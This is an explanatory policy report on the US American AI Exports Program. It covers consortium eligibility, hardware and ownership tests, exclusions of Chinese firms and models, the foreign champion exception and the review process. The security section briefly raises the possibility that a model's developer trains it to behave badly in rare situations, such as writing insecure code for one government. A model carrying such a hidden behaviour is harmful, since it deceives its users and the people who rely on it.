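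*America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urges the government to explicitly accept American-operated cloud services as a form of export, and ideally to favor them in countries that aren't close American allies. It argues that these services are usually faster to deploy and more secure than hardware sales, and that customers are more likely to stay. The call allows cloud services in a package but doesn't explain how to calculate their US content. If that content were counted as zero, the hardware test would discourage teams from offering the kind of export the think tank considers best.

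### Who has to own the model

The ownership test requires US persons or entities to own and control at least 51 percent of any company that owns the intellectual property in a model, regardless of where the model was developed. Owners also cannot have ties to countries of concern, such as China.

A model from a Toronto laboratory can therefore pass if an American company owns the laboratory, while a model from an Iowa laboratory fails if its owner is a Japanese company, even if every researcher is American. The Japanese company would need an exception as a National Champion Enterprise, which is available only for a package meant for Japan.

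A startup that raises money abroad may fail the ownership test. Suppose Americans own 54 percent of Prairie Scan's model developer, and European and Gulf investors own the rest. If the developer raises more foreign money and the American stake falls to 49 percent, its model no longer qualifies, even though its staff, offices and software haven't changed. The developer could still be eligible to lead a consortium, because the rule for anchor members is based on where a company and its ultimate parent are located, and a group of separate foreign investors doesn't necessarily count as a parent.

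The words "owned and controlled" also seem to require both ownership and control. If Americans held 60 percent of a company's shares, but a French founder had special shares with most of the votes, the company would meet the ownership half of the test and probably fail the control half. The call doesn't explain how to measure 51 percent of control, or how far a publicly traded company has to trace its shareholders, many of which may be funds that invest for people in several countries.

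Unlike the hardware test, the ownership test doesn't allow averaging. It applies to "any entity that owns the intellectual property for the model", so a team can't use four American-owned models to make up for a fifth whose owner is French. The same wording could disqualify a model that an American company and a French university own together, because the university wouldn't meet the test.

Failing the ownership test also has more serious consequences. Commerce wrote that missing 51 percent doesn't automatically disqualify a proposal, but it was referring only to hardware. In its FAQs, the department says it may reject a proposal if, for example, the team can't affirm that it meets the ownership requirements. Simpson Thacher therefore seems right to describe ownership as a requirement, subject to the exception for foreign champions and a special rule for open-weight models.

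### The route for open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then download and run the model within the terms of its license. Even if the developer is foreign, it doesn't have to operate the model for the customer.

For these models, an American company can satisfy the 51 percent ownership test in the developer's place. To do so, the company must meet the ownership conditions itself and provide the "deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security, and support functions" needed to include the model in the package. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The condition on ties to countries of concern still applies to the model's owner, and Commerce separately excludes open-weight models from Chinese developers.

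Suppose Prairie Scan finds that a French laboratory's open-weight model recognizes cassava diseases best. An American company could install the model on the ministries' servers, connect it to the app, train it on photos from East African farms, protect it from tampering, and help the ministries when something breaks. The package could then pass the ownership test without any American stake in the laboratory.

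The laboratory might not have to join the consortium, because free weights add nothing to the contract value. If the American company's work accounts for most of what the customer pays for the model layer, that company must join instead.

If the laboratory kept the model closed and sold access over the internet, it could not use this route and would need an exception as a National Champion Enterprise. That exception could cover a package for France but not one for Kenya. A foreign developer that wants its technology in American packages for countries other than its own therefore has a reason to publish its weights, although it may then earn little from the sales.

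It is unclear how much of the work the American company must do itself. Simpson Thacher summarizes the role as deploying, integrating and fine-tuning the model, but Commerce's list also includes security and support. A company that installed the model and then sent every technical problem to the French laboratory might not qualify. Two American companies that split the work might also have trouble qualifying, since the call refers to "an entity" that provides the functions. But Commerce asks only for the functions needed to make the model part of the package, so a model that already worked well might not need fine-tuning.

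The route gives American companies less leverage over the customer than owning the model would. A Kenyan ministry could later download the same weights and hire a Nairobi company to run them. The American company would then have to offer better service or a lower price to keep the contract.

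## How the call excludes Chinese firms and models

Prairie Scan could use a French laboratory's open-weight model if an American company installed and supported it. But Commerce excludes Qwen and Kimi, the open-weight models of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, even if an American company does all the work of running them. The department is less strict about Chinese hardware, which applicants may only have to disclose.

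### Which countries are on the list

Commerce didn't name China in the call. It excluded companies from any "country of concern" and took the definition from section 8521 of the annual defense law for 2026 (Public Law 119-60), enacted on 18 December 2025. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) lists six countries:

- the People's Republic of China, including Hong Kong and Macau;
- Cuba;
- Iran;
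- North Korea;
- Russia;
- Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros".

Taiwan isn't on the list, so these rules don't affect the Taiwanese factories that make most American AI chips.

It is unclear whether the exclusion still covers Venezuela. Shalal (2026), in *US Treasury drops Venezuela from countries facing outbound US investment restrictions*, reported in October that the Treasury had left the country out of its proposed investment rules because Maduro was no longer in power. A Venezuelan software company could argue that the wording of the law also removes Venezuela from the exports program's exclusion. But the Treasury's proposal covers only investment, and it was open for comment until 7 December.

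Congress wrote section 8521 to control American investment abroad. It lets the Treasury Secretary prohibit Americans from investing in certain companies tied to the listed countries, in fields that include advanced chips, AI and quantum computing, and it requires Americans to report some investments that remain legal. According to the US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), Congress wanted to stop American money from supporting an adversary's military modernization, surveillance and human rights abuses. A 2023 executive order had already restricted such investment, but only in China.

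The exports program deals with Chinese technology in American packages. Commerce took the program's list of countries from the law on American investment in Chinese companies but wrote its own ownership test, so the same company can be covered by one and not the other. For example, the investment law covers a joint venture owned half by an Ohio company and half by a Chinese company, because its threshold is 50 percent. Commerce's usual test requires a majority, so the venture could probably join a consortium if the Chinese partner didn't also have most of the votes.

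### Different rules for different roles

The International Trade Administration set the exclusions according to what a company does in the package.

| Role | Rule on companies from countries of concern |
|---|---|
| Consortium member, subcontractor or local partner | Excluded if incorporated or mainly based there, or if a government, company or citizen from there has a majority of the votes or equity |
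| Owner of an AI model | Excluded if "owned or controlled through a voting or ownership interest" from there, with no mention of a majority |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Excluded on the same terms as a member |
| Provider of hardware or related infrastructure | Applicant must disclose the product or service |

A local partner is a company in the buyer's country that helps with installation, training or maintenance. If a Chinese telecommunications company owned 60 percent of a Nairobi IT firm, Prairie Scan couldn't use the firm to train ministry staff, even if the ministry already worked with and trusted it.

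The rule on incorporation can also exclude American-owned companies. Suppose Prairie Scan's American server maker assembles some machines through a wholly owned subsidiary in Suzhou. The subsidiary can't be a subcontractor because it is incorporated in China.

The call makes no exception to the exclusion for members, subcontractors or local partners. A proposal that includes an excluded company isn't eligible for the national interest determination, whatever its other merits. Simpson Thacher reads the exception for National Champion Enterprises as unavailable to companies from countries of concern.

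The rules on models depend partly on whether the developer has published the weights. If an American company bought all the rights to a Chinese laboratory's unpublished model, the model could pass the ownership test, because that test depends on who owns the model now. If the laboratory had published the weights before the sale and the model was still open-weight, it would be excluded, because the exclusion for open-weight models depends on who developed them.

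### Is Chinese hardware allowed?

Simpson Thacher calls the exclusion of Chinese companies and technologies "near total". The main gap is in hardware. Applicants must disclose any hardware-layer product or service that comes from a company in a country of concern, "whether a consortium member or not". But such a company can't be a member or a subcontractor, so it isn't clear what an eligible applicant would have to disclose.

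There are at least three ways to read these rules together:

- Chinese companies may sell equipment or parts to the consortium, as long as they don't become subcontractors. A subcontractor would be a company that takes on part of the consortium's own work, such as building a data center.
- Chinese companies may not supply anything, and the disclosure is a way to catch violations.
- Hardware is an exception to the ban, so a Chinese company could even be a member if the applicant disclosed its role.

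The text gives some support to the reading that hardware is an exception. The agency's rules for members in particular layers exclude Chinese companies from data, security and applications, but don't mention hardware. However, the agency then excluded Chinese companies as members in general and made this a condition of eligibility, which makes the hardware exception hard to defend.

The disclosure seems to be meant for more than catching violations. If that were its only purpose, compliant applicants would have nothing to report, and it would be strange to ask for it only in hardware, since a Chinese company in the security layer would be at least as worrying.

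The remaining reading, which distinguishes suppliers from subcontractors, is probably the best because it gives both rules a purpose. But the call doesn't define "subcontractor", and elsewhere in it the agency tells applicants to identify subcontractors when this is necessary to calculate US hardware content. This suggests that a company selling equipment can be a subcontractor.

Simpson Thacher lists both the ban on subcontractors and the disclosure rule without reconciling them. The Department of Commerce doesn't address the problem in its FAQs. A cautious applicant would avoid direct contracts with Chinese hardware companies and disclose any Chinese equipment that reached the package through a third party.

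Most of the exclusions also apply to companies rather than to technology. For example, Prairie Scan might sort photos with a free software library written by programmers at a Chinese company. The programmers aren't members or subcontractors, and the library isn't an AI model, so no rule in the call clearly excludes the library.

### A server with Chinese parts

Suppose the American server maker, whose machines account for $30 million of Prairie Scan's package, buys fans and cables from a company in Shenzhen. The parts cost $300,000, or 1 percent of the servers' value, so they hardly affect the calculation of US content. The call does not ban a server simply because it contains Chinese-made parts.

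But the Shenzhen company might count as a subcontractor. It probably isn't one in the ordinary sense of the word, because it has no contract with Prairie Scan and may not know that the package exists. If the server maker instead hired a Chinese company to assemble the machines for the package, the ban would almost certainly apply, because that company would be doing part of the consortium's work.

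It's also unclear whether Prairie Scan has to disclose the fans. The rule covers products "included in the package", and the product here could be the fan or the whole server. If it's the server, there is nothing to disclose, because the provider is American. If every part counts, Prairie Scan might have to trace thousands of components, because the call sets no minimum value. Commerce allows "reasonable efforts" for calculating US content, but the disclosure rule doesn't include that phrase.

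Disclosure would be easier to decide if Prairie Scan listed a Chinese cooling unit separately, because the Department of Commerce counts cooling as hardware and the unit would be a product in its own right. Whether the package could include the unit would still depend on the meaning of "subcontractor".

A part's price isn't a good guide to its security risk. A cheap network controller that handles all of a server's traffic could do more damage than an expensive steel rack. Officials consider a package's security in the national interest determination, so they could object to a part even if the applicant disclosed it properly.

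### A US company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder

For example, an Ohio company that sells data-labeling software and is owned 70 percent by Americans and 30 percent by a Chinese investor could join a consortium, even as the anchor member, because the investor doesn't have a majority. The company would be excluded if the investor's shares carried extra votes that gave the investor more than half of the votes, since a majority of either votes or equity is disqualifying.

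If the company owns an AI model, the answer is much less certain. The company passes the 51 percent test for American ownership if Americans also control it. But it also must not be "owned or controlled through a voting or ownership interest" by a Chinese company or citizen, and a 30 percent stake is certainly an ownership interest.

The agency used the phrase "majority voting or equity interest" six times elsewhere in the call, so it may have left out "majority" here on purpose. The American ownership requirement is a stronger reason to think that some minority stakes count. If Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of a model's owner, no Chinese investor can have a majority, so a separate ban on Chinese majorities would add almost nothing.

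On the other hand, the rule can't sensibly cover every Chinese stake. If it did, a single Chinese citizen with ten shares in a large American technology company would disqualify its models. The agency also wrote "owned or controlled", and people don't usually say that a 1 percent shareholder owns or controls a company.

Officials will probably take a position somewhere in between, based on what the investor can do. A 30 percent shareholder with no board seat has little power in a company where one American owns the other 70 percent. The same stake could give the Chinese investor effective control if the remaining shares belonged to hundreds of small investors, or if the Chinese investor could veto the budget. The company could reduce the risk by buying back some of the Chinese investor's shares before applying, but the call doesn't specify a percentage at which it would be safe.

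### An American model built on Qwen or Kimi

Suppose Prairie Scan's model developer downloads Kimi, trains it further on photos of diseased crops and calls the result CropSight. The developer is entirely American-owned and runs CropSight in an American data center.

If the developer had put the original Kimi in the package, the consortium would be ineligible, because Commerce "will not designate any consortium" with an open-weight model from a developer in a country of concern. Having an American company host and support the model, as the call allows for a French model, wouldn't help, since that arrangement replaces only the requirement of American ownership.

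CropSight is harder because two companies contributed to it. The call doesn't explain when a modified model counts as a new one. The American developer has some arguments:

- It created the final product and might own the rights to its changes.
- If it keeps CropSight's weights private, CropSight isn't an open-weight model, and the ban mentions only those.

But these arguments seem fairly weak. In the rule for foreign open-weight models, the agency treats fine-tuning as a service that an American company performs on someone else's model, and it still requires the original owner to be free of ties to countries of concern. If fine-tuning made a model American, that requirement would have little purpose, and a developer could avoid the whole ban with a few hours of extra training.

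Moonshot may also still own rights in the part of CropSight that came from Kimi, because a license to use and change the weights doesn't necessarily transfer ownership of them. If it does, CropSight would fail the ownership test, since one Chinese part-owner is enough to disqualify it. The developer might reply that Moonshot owns rights in Kimi but not in CropSight. The call doesn't settle whether that is correct.

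The case for exclusion gets weaker as the Chinese contribution gets smaller. If the developer trained a new model from scratch and used Kimi only to write some practice questions, CropSight would contain none of Kimi's weights. If the developer only borrowed a design idea from one of Moonshot's papers, it would be hard to call Moonshot the developer of CropSight in any sense. Commerce hasn't specified in the call or the FAQs how much Chinese contribution would exclude a model.

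An applicant might not know that it has this problem, because the call explicitly requires disclosure of Chinese products only in the hardware layer. A company in the application layer might use a small speech-recognition model based on Qwen, and neither Prairie Scan nor the officials reading its proposal would necessarily notice. Prairie Scan has to provide enough ownership information for Commerce to check compliance, so a careful anchor would ask every member which models its products were built on.

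It is also unclear how the ban applies to a cloud company that supplies Prairie Scan with computing but offers Qwen to its other customers. The ban refers to a "consortium with" Chinese open-weight models, which could in theory exclude that company's team. It more likely means models in the package, since the rest of the section is about what the package contains.

The effect of these exclusions depends on how many American companies build on Chinese weights. No one can tell from the total of 78 applications how many teams had to replace a model or decided not to apply. Small application companies probably have the most to lose, because starting from free weights saves them the cost of training a large model. Prairie Scan's developer could repeat its training with an American or French model, but it would have to test the new version on every crop again. If Commerce had rejected the package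 because of Kimi, the developer could have switched models and submitted a revised proposal.

### A Singapore company with Chinese founders

Eligibility depends on where a company is based and who owns and controls it when it applies. The call has no rule against Chinese founders as such, so a security software company started in Singapore by two Chinese citizens would not be excluded just because of who founded it.

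The company can probably join a consortium if the founders have sold most of their shares and now hold 20 percent each, but not if one of them still has 60 percent. The case is less clear if each has 30 percent, because they have a majority only together, and the call refers to a majority interest held by "an entity or national" of a country of concern. Section 8521 doesn't settle this. For the investment law, it adds together the stakes of governments, political leaders and companies from the listed countries, but doesn't mention those of ordinary citizens. The founders could argue that their shares count separately, though an official could reply that two founders who always vote together control the company in practice.

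The company could also be ineligible because of its location. If its registered office is in Singapore but its managers and most of its engineers work in Beijing, its principal place of business may be in China. The call doesn't specify whether the location of managers, staff or sales determines the principal place of business.

Supplying a model would be harder than supplying security software. Like the French laboratory, the company would have to publish the model's weights or seek an exception for its home country. Even founders with 20 percent each might then be a problem, because the rule for model owners doesn't specify majority ownership. The founders' stakes could also matter for chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership by people in China and certain other countries.

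The same wording could exclude some American startups. For example, a Chinese citizen with a US green card might own 60 percent of a company in Iowa. Section 8521 of the investment law classes her as a "United States person" because she is a permanent resident. But she is still a citizen of a country of concern, and the exports program excludes companies whose majority owner is a "national" of one. Read literally, the rule would exclude her company until she became a US citizen or sold some of her shares. Commerce may not have intended this.

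### Security and the cost of excluding free models

The security case for exclusion is easiest to make for companies with continuing access to a customer's system. A Chinese company that labeled hospital records or maintained a ministry's servers might be able to copy data, and the Chinese government might demand it. The same risk applies to a Chinese model that customers use over the internet, since their questions pass through the developer's computers.

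This reason doesn't apply in the same way to downloaded weights. If the Kenyan ministry ran Kimi on its own servers and blocked outside connections, Moonshot wouldn't receive the farmers' records. A developer could still train a model to behave badly in rare situations, for example to write insecure code for a particular government. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights alone, and fine-tuning might not remove the behavior. The call doesn't cite evidence that Qwen or Kimi has such a flaw, and a buyer could have the same worry about any foreign model, including an American one.

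US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) bans the use of technology from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on the intelligence agencies' systems, which include some of the most sensitive computers in the US government. By contrast, Commerce applies its exclusion to every package, so a crop-disease app is subject to the same rule as a defense application.

The program aims partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, and this explains the breadth of the exclusion better than security does. If American diplomats promoted a package built on Qwen, they would help spread Alibaba's technology, even if the model were safe. Minor hardware parts don't raise the same concern, because buying a server with a Chinese fan doesn't make a foreign ministry dependent on Chinese AI.

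The main objection to the rule is that it excludes cheap models that some buyers already use. For example, a ministry that had spent a year adapting Qwen to a local language would have to repeat some of that work if it bought the model layer of an American package. It might also have to pay for each use of the new model, while it could run Qwen for the cost of the computers and staff.

The objection is stronger for small software sales than for large data center projects, because the model makes up a larger share of the price. Prairie Scan's full package costs $108 million, including $12 million for the model. If building on Kimi would halve the cost of the model, the ban adds $6 million, or less than 6 percent of the total. For a ministry that already has servers and wants only the model and the $15 million app, the same $6 million is 22 percent of the price.

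Buyers can also get around the ban. The rules cover what a consortium offers, and nothing in the call stops a ministry from installing Qwen, a Chinese model, on American servers it bought through the program. Doing so would reduce the ministry's costs. It is less clear whether a consortium member could help with the installation. If the installation were part of the package, Commerce might treat Qwen as part of it too.

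## How firms from other countries can take part

A company from France, South Korea or Kenya faces far fewer restrictions than a Chinese one. It can't lead a consortium, but it can join one as an ordinary member or work for one as a subcontractor or local partner. In exceptional cases, it can also be the main hardware supplier or the model supplier, roles that the Commerce Department normally reserves for American companies. The department calls a foreign company in either role a National Champion Enterprise.

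| Route | What the company may supply | What the team must show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | Data tools, security and applications, even as the largest supplier; a smaller share of the hardware | The company's role, and enough about its owners to check eligibility | Can't lead, be the largest hardware supplier or supply its own closed model |
| Subcontractor | The same kinds of products, but not the largest share of a layer | Little, unless the company is a major outside supplier or affects the US-content figure | The same as for members |
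| Local partner | Installation, integration, training and maintenance | Nothing, though the team may describe its partners | Must be located in the buyer's country |
| National Champion Enterprise | The largest share of the hardware, the model, or both | Why including the company advances the US national interest | Home country only |

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Whichever route the company takes, it must also meet the rules on countries of concern.

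### Ordinary members

Commerce doesn't require companies that supply data tools, security or applications to be American-owned. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, the German companies SAP and Siemens were among those that showed some enthusiasm for the program in 2025. SAP could supply business software to a consortium selling in Brazil without needing an exception. If its software were the most valuable part of the application layer, SAP would have to be a member of the consortium.

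The rules are stricter for foreign hardware suppliers. GPPi also mentions Ericsson, the Swedish maker of network equipment. Ericsson could join the same consortium, but Commerce allows a foreign company to be the largest hardware supplier only "in exceptional cases".

A team could break this rule by accident. Suppose an American chipmaker supplies $40 million of accelerators, Ericsson $30 million of network equipment and another American company $20 million of cooling equipment. If the team cuts the accelerators to $25 million, Ericsson becomes the largest supplier, although the two American companies still provide $45 million of the $75 million total. No exception is available in Brazil, so the team would have to buy less from Ericsson or get more of the other equipment from a single American company.

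The limit on foreign suppliers can also conflict with the US-content test. Servers made at a Korean company's Texas factory for a package aimed at Japan might have 70 percent US content. But if they were the largest item in the hardware layer, the company might still need an exception, which it could get only for South Korea.

The Texas case depends on what "foreign enterprise" means, which the International Trade Administration didn't define in the call. The factory's owner could argue that its Texas subsidiary is an American company. The agency explicitly covered subsidiaries of foreign parents in its rule for anchor members, but not in its rule for hardware suppliers.

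### American subsidiaries of foreign companies

The rule for anchors is much clearer. It excludes companies with a foreign ultimate parent, so Siemens' American business can be a member but can't lead. Simpson Thacher notes that the rule also disqualifies affiliates and branches.

The parent's place of registration matters as well as its main place of business. A software company with all its managers and staff in Ohio couldn't be an anchor if its ultimate parent were registered in Ireland. The French subsidiary of an American company couldn't be an anchor either, because it isn't organized under US law, though its American parent could lead instead.

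A foreign company that wants to take part needs an American partner to lead the team. The partner has reason to check the foreign company carefully, because the Department of Commerce says in its FAQs that it may reject a package if people associated with a member are under criminal investigation over compliance with export controls.

### Subcontractors and local partners

Working as a subcontractor can be simpler for a small foreign company, but the rules on models still apply. The ownership test applies to whoever owns the model, so a French laboratory can't avoid it by supplying a closed model through an American member.

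Applicants don't have to describe their local partners, but a team selling to a Kenyan ministry might want to, since it would show who could repair the system on short notice.

Giving work to a local partner may cause a problem for a team that uses a foreign open-weight model. An American company has to install and support the model, but local partners typically do that work. A Nairobi firm could probably train the ministry's staff, but if it also installed and maintained the model, officials might decide that no American company was filling the required role.

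A foreign company may do better as a customer. For example, a Kenyan telecommunications company could buy American servers through a package and rent out the capacity to local businesses. The rules for members and subcontractors wouldn't apply to it. If it instead rented its own data center to the consortium, which sold the computing to a ministry, it would be a supplier in the hardware layer. It might then need to become a National Champion Enterprise if its contract was the largest in that layer.

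### How the champion exception works

A foreign company can't apply for champion status by itself. The process runs through the consortium's proposal:

1. The anchor lists the foreign company as a member and asks Commerce to treat it as a National Champion Enterprise.
2. In the proposal's national interest statement, the anchor explains why including the company would be good for the United States.
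3. Commerce consults the other agencies, as it does for every package.
4. The Commerce Secretary decides whether designating the package, with the foreign company in it, would advance the national interest.
5. If the Secretary approves, the package is for the champion's home country only.

The exception can lift the US-content requirement for hardware, the American ownership requirement for models, or both. In theory, a package could have a foreign cloud service and a foreign model, as long as an American anchor led the team. Commerce hasn't explained what makes a case exceptional. GPPi describes these decisions as largely discretionary, without clear criteria.

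It's also unclear whether a foreign company can get an exception for a model that is a minor part of the package. Suppose an American model accounts for $10 million of the model layer and a closed French model for legal documents accounts for $2 million. The French model fails the ownership test, so it would need an exception. But the exception is for champions, which the agency defined as companies "providing the highest value products and services" in the hardware and model layers, and the French company doesn't meet that definition. A literal reading would make it easier to include the company as the main supplier than as a minor one. Officials probably didn't intend this, since elsewhere in the same passage they referred more generally to a foreign company that provides the models.

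### A French model in France and in Morocco

GPPi suggests that the French developer Mistral, for example, could supply the model for a package aimed at France if American companies supplied the hardware, infrastructure and other layers. The call is a little more flexible, because European companies could also supply the data, security and application layers.

An American cloud company might want to sell French hospitals a system that summarizes patient records using one of Mistral's closed models. If the company were the anchor and the largest hardware supplier, only the model would need an exception. In the national interest statement, the company might argue that the hospitals want a French model and that including Mistral would let American companies sell them the computing.

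The strength of this argument may depend on what else the buyer is considering. Commerce wrote that a proposal will generally be stronger if American involvement could influence a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. If the hospitals were considering a Chinese system, Mistral's participation could help keep that system out. If they would otherwise buy an entirely French system, the package would still bring American companies business, but it wouldn't make France less dependent on China.

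If the same team wanted to sell the same system to hospitals in Morocco, it couldn't use the exception, because Morocco isn't Mistral's home country. This is true however strong the case for the sale, and the hospitals might like Mistral's model because many of their records are in French. Pillsbury also reads the rule as excluding third-country markets. Mistral would have to change what it supplies or who owns it.

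| What Mistral supplies | Package for France | Package for Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | Only as a National Champion Enterprise | Not eligible |
| An open-weight model that a qualifying American company deploys and supports | Eligible without an exception | Eligible without an exception |
| An application that runs on an American model | Eligible as an ordinary member | Eligible as an ordinary member |
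| A closed model, after American investors take 51 percent ownership and control | Eligible without an exception | Eligible without an exception |

Selling a majority of the company to enter one export program would be a drastic step. Publishing the weights is more plausible, but Mistral would lose some control over the model. The team could also sell the closed model in Morocco without the program's help, because the rules apply only to what goes into a designated package.

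A package for the whole European Union would be harder to classify, because Commerce lets teams target a regional bloc but limits champions to their "home country", which for Mistral would presumably be France. A cautious team would propose one package for France with Mistral's model and another for the rest of the bloc with an American model.

### Where the exception came from

Commerce raised the idea in its October 2025 request for information (Federal Register, 2025), where it also asked whether to create a "trusted partner" program to certify foreign companies or countries. The call for proposals includes no such program, and Commerce chose instead to decide on champions case by case.

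Several business groups then argued for foreign participation. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American trade association, warned that a "zero-sum offering" would undermine the effort to export American AI (NFTC 2025). Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Opens 'AI Export Program' to Foreign Firms* describes the eventual rule as partly reflecting comments from the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. Those comments may have encouraged Commerce to keep the idea.

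The exception may also be less useful to the Korean companies than Asia Business Daily suggests. The paper describes champions as companies providing "high added value", but Commerce requires a hardware champion to supply the highest value in the layer. A company that sells memory to an American accelerator maker usually won't meet that condition, and doesn't need to, because its chips can be included in the package as part of the accelerators. If Samsung became the largest hardware supplier, it could be a champion only in a package for South Korea.

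In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the idea official at the India AI Impact Summit by announcing a National Champions Initiative within the exports program. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Commerce would include partner countries' leading AI companies in "customized American AI Export stacks". Officials presented this as a way for American technology to strengthen other countries' AI industries. William Kimmitt, who later signed the call, was in the American delegation.

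The February announcement seems broader than the April rule because it didn't limit champions to exceptional cases, or to hardware and models. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the wider program as helping partners build "sovereign" capabilities on American chips, cloud services and models. An Indian company that built a medical application on an American model would fit that description well, but under the call for proposals it would be an ordinary member.

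This difference may explain some of the confusion about who needs the exception. The champion provision is in the call, but the Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* attributes it to Trump's executive order. The article gives a German cybersecurity firm, a Japanese data center manufacturer and a British cloud provider as examples of companies that could take part. All three could join a consortium, but the German firm wouldn't need champion status. Each of the other two would need it only if it were the largest hardware supplier, and then only for packages in its own country.

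### The American "national champions"

In November 2026, journalists began using the phrase "national champions" for American companies. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration would give this title to more than two dozen companies, including those three, Amazon and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* (2026) used the same phrase in its headline.

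None of these companies can be a National Champion Enterprise under the call, because that term applies only to foreign companies. The journalists used "national champion" in the more common sense of a company that its own government backs against foreign competitors, such as Nvidia in the United States or Mistral in France.

The reported list of champions was probably the list of companies in the exports program. The Journal expected Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to announce it within a week and described packages of American chips, models and other products. Commerce designated the 33 packages the day after the Journal's report. The numbers don't match exactly, since the packages have 19 anchor companies, but the Journal may have counted other members. The two lists may be separate, though, because Stan wrote as late as 19 November that the champions were "reportedly set to be named".

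It is unclear whether any of the 33 packages includes a foreign champion. Neither Stan's article on the designations nor INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026) mentions one, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because both articles focus on the anchors, which have to be American. The on-demand route might suit foreign champions better, since each deal already has a particular buyer and country. However, Commerce wrote the April rules on champions for pre-set consortia and may set different rules for single deals.

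## How proposals were judged, and which were chosen

The Commerce Secretary must approve a package whether it has a foreign champion or is American from its chips to its applications. The Secretary decides whether designating the package would serve the national interest. The International Trade Administration described this decision in little more than a page of the spring call, leaving officials a great deal of freedom.

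### The national interest determination

Officials first check whether a proposal is eligible. Most of the reasons for failing at this point are fairly mechanical, such as a Chinese subcontractor or a missing layer. Officials then ask whether the package would advance the aims of Executive Order 14320, which are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. They take four things into account:

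- compliance with the program's requirements;
- potential to advance the order's policy goals;
- national security posture, which includes export controls, the likely users and uses of the technology, and cybersecurity;
- cybersecurity design, including how well it fits American standards.

The list adds little to the basic question beyond security, which appears in two of the four items. The item on policy goals repeats the question, and a proposal already has to meet most of the requirements to be eligible.

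Applicants get their most specific guidance on cybersecurity. Commerce refers them to two publications by NIST, the department's standards institute. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing security risks, while Special Publication 800-53B sets minimum safeguards for federal computer systems at three levels, depending on how much harm a breach would do. Prairie Scan, the hypothetical crop-disease company, could check its protection of farmers' records against the middle level, or use another framework that suits East African buyers. It would find it much harder to determine what a good "national security posture" is for its app.

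The four considerations have no fixed weights, and none is necessarily decisive. Commerce wrote that the weights may vary with the proposal, the target market and the national interest. This is circular, because officials are supposed to use the weights to determine the national interest.

The program has no scoring formula. Many grant competitions rank applications by score and fund them from the top until the money runs out. This program has no funds to divide, and Commerce set no limit on the number of packages, writing that "any proposal determined to be in the national interest will be designated".

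Applicants don't formally compete with each other. If Prairie Scan and a rival both offered crop apps to East Africa, officials could accept both. They should turn Prairie Scan down only if they thought designating its package wouldn't serve the national interest, not just because the rival's package was better. In practice, officials might see less value in the tenth package for a market than in the first. Commerce ruled out ranking proposals by a fixed formula, but it didn't rule out comparing them.

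The promise to designate every qualifying package is also weaker than it seems, because the Secretary decides which packages qualify and Commerce stated elsewhere in the call that it has no obligation to designate any proposal.

Commerce has to consult the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, but the call gives none of them a veto. If the State Department wanted to help a friendly government buy a package and the War Department worried about who would use the chips, the Secretary of Commerce could side with either. The amount of consultation may vary by proposal, because officials consult the other agencies during the detailed review only "as appropriate to the issues presented". The Energy Department might study a plan for a large data center closely and barely look at a package of cloud software.

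### What a proposal had to contain

Each application had eight required parts:

1. the consortium's members, their roles and enough about their owners to check eligibility;
2. a concise description of the package, including its value, its US hardware content and its privacy and security measures;
3. the target markets;
4. an outline of who would build, own, operate, deliver and support the package;
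5. the federal support the team wanted, such as a loan guarantee, political risk insurance or a feasibility study;
6. a statement of how the package would serve the national interest;
7. any hardware-layer products or services from countries of concern;
8. possible export-control issues, and the team's program for complying with the rules.

Teams could also describe their local partners, training for the buyer's staff, and any energy or telecommunications needs. They could include letters of intent or other evidence that buyers were interested.

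Letters of intent were optional because a pre-set team doesn't need a buyer. But Commerce also wrote that a proposal for a market with "demonstrated demand" would generally have a stronger case. A letter from the Kenyan agriculture ministry would be an easy way for Prairie Scan to show this. Companies that already have foreign customers therefore have some advantage, though companies without them can also apply.

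Each team had to name at least one country or regional bloc as a target market, identify the foreign competition there, and explain why its offer would advance American interests. Any foreign rival counted, so Prairie Scan would list both a French software company and a Chinese cloud company if both were selling to the ministry, but only the Chinese company would help Prairie Scan show that American involvement could keep a buyer away from a country of concern.

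Applicants have a reason to exaggerate this kind of competition, and the call doesn't require evidence of how serious it is. A Chinese company that has already offered the ministry a price is a more serious rival than one that only has an office in Nairobi, but a proposal could describe both as competitors. Commerce could check these claims with its own staff in many of these markets.

### The timetable

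Commerce planned to consider proposals on a rolling basis. It would check within 14 business days whether a proposal was complete, and decide within 60 calendar days after that.

| | Proposal filed on 1 April | Proposal filed on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check due by | 21 April | 21 July |
| Decision due by | 20 June | 19 September |
| Public announcement | 16 November | 16 November |
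| Time from due date to announcement | 149 days | 58 days |

The dates are approximate, partly because the call is inconsistent about the time allowed for a decision. It gives 14 business days at the start but "14 days" in the section on the review. If Commerce meant calendar days, a decision on a complete proposal filed on the last day would have been due by 12 September.

Commerce announced the designations about eight weeks after the later of the two deadlines in the table. Some decisions may still have been on time, because the 60 days begin only when officials consider a proposal complete, and they can ask for clarification before then. If a team took a month to answer a question about its shareholders, the deadline for deciding on its proposal would have moved back by about a month. The department also said only that it "intends" to follow the timetable.

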